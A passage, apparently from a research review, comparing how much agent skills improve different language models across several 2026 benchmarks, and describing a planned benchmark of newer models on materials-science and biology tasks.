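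In *WikiSkill* (2026), by contrast, skills that the system developed from experience added 12.3 points for the smallest Qwen model and 23.9 for the largest. In *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026), a GPT model scored higher than a Qwen model before skills were added, and it also gained more from the same skills in all three harnesses. On 32 of 87 tasks, the same skills helped one combination of model and harness and hurt another. *SkillForgeBench* (2026) may explain part of the disagreement. Skills raised partial scores by similar amounts for all models, but stronger models more often met every requirement.

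A skill can help only if the model is able to follow it, and it adds little if the model can already do the task. Skills may therefore help most with tasks just beyond what a model can do alone. As models improve, general instructions for well-known software will probably become less useful. Skills that record a laboratory's own conventions, or gene labels that changed last month, should stay useful longer because even a better model cannot infer them.

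Most of these comparisons use models that are now well behind the best. For *SkillBuffBench*, Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026) plan to run 11 newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, in four harnesses on research tasks from materials science and biology. Each model will attempt the tasks without skills, with skills that a person selected, and with a skill library it must search itself. The runs are still in progress, and the benchmark has only four tasks so far.
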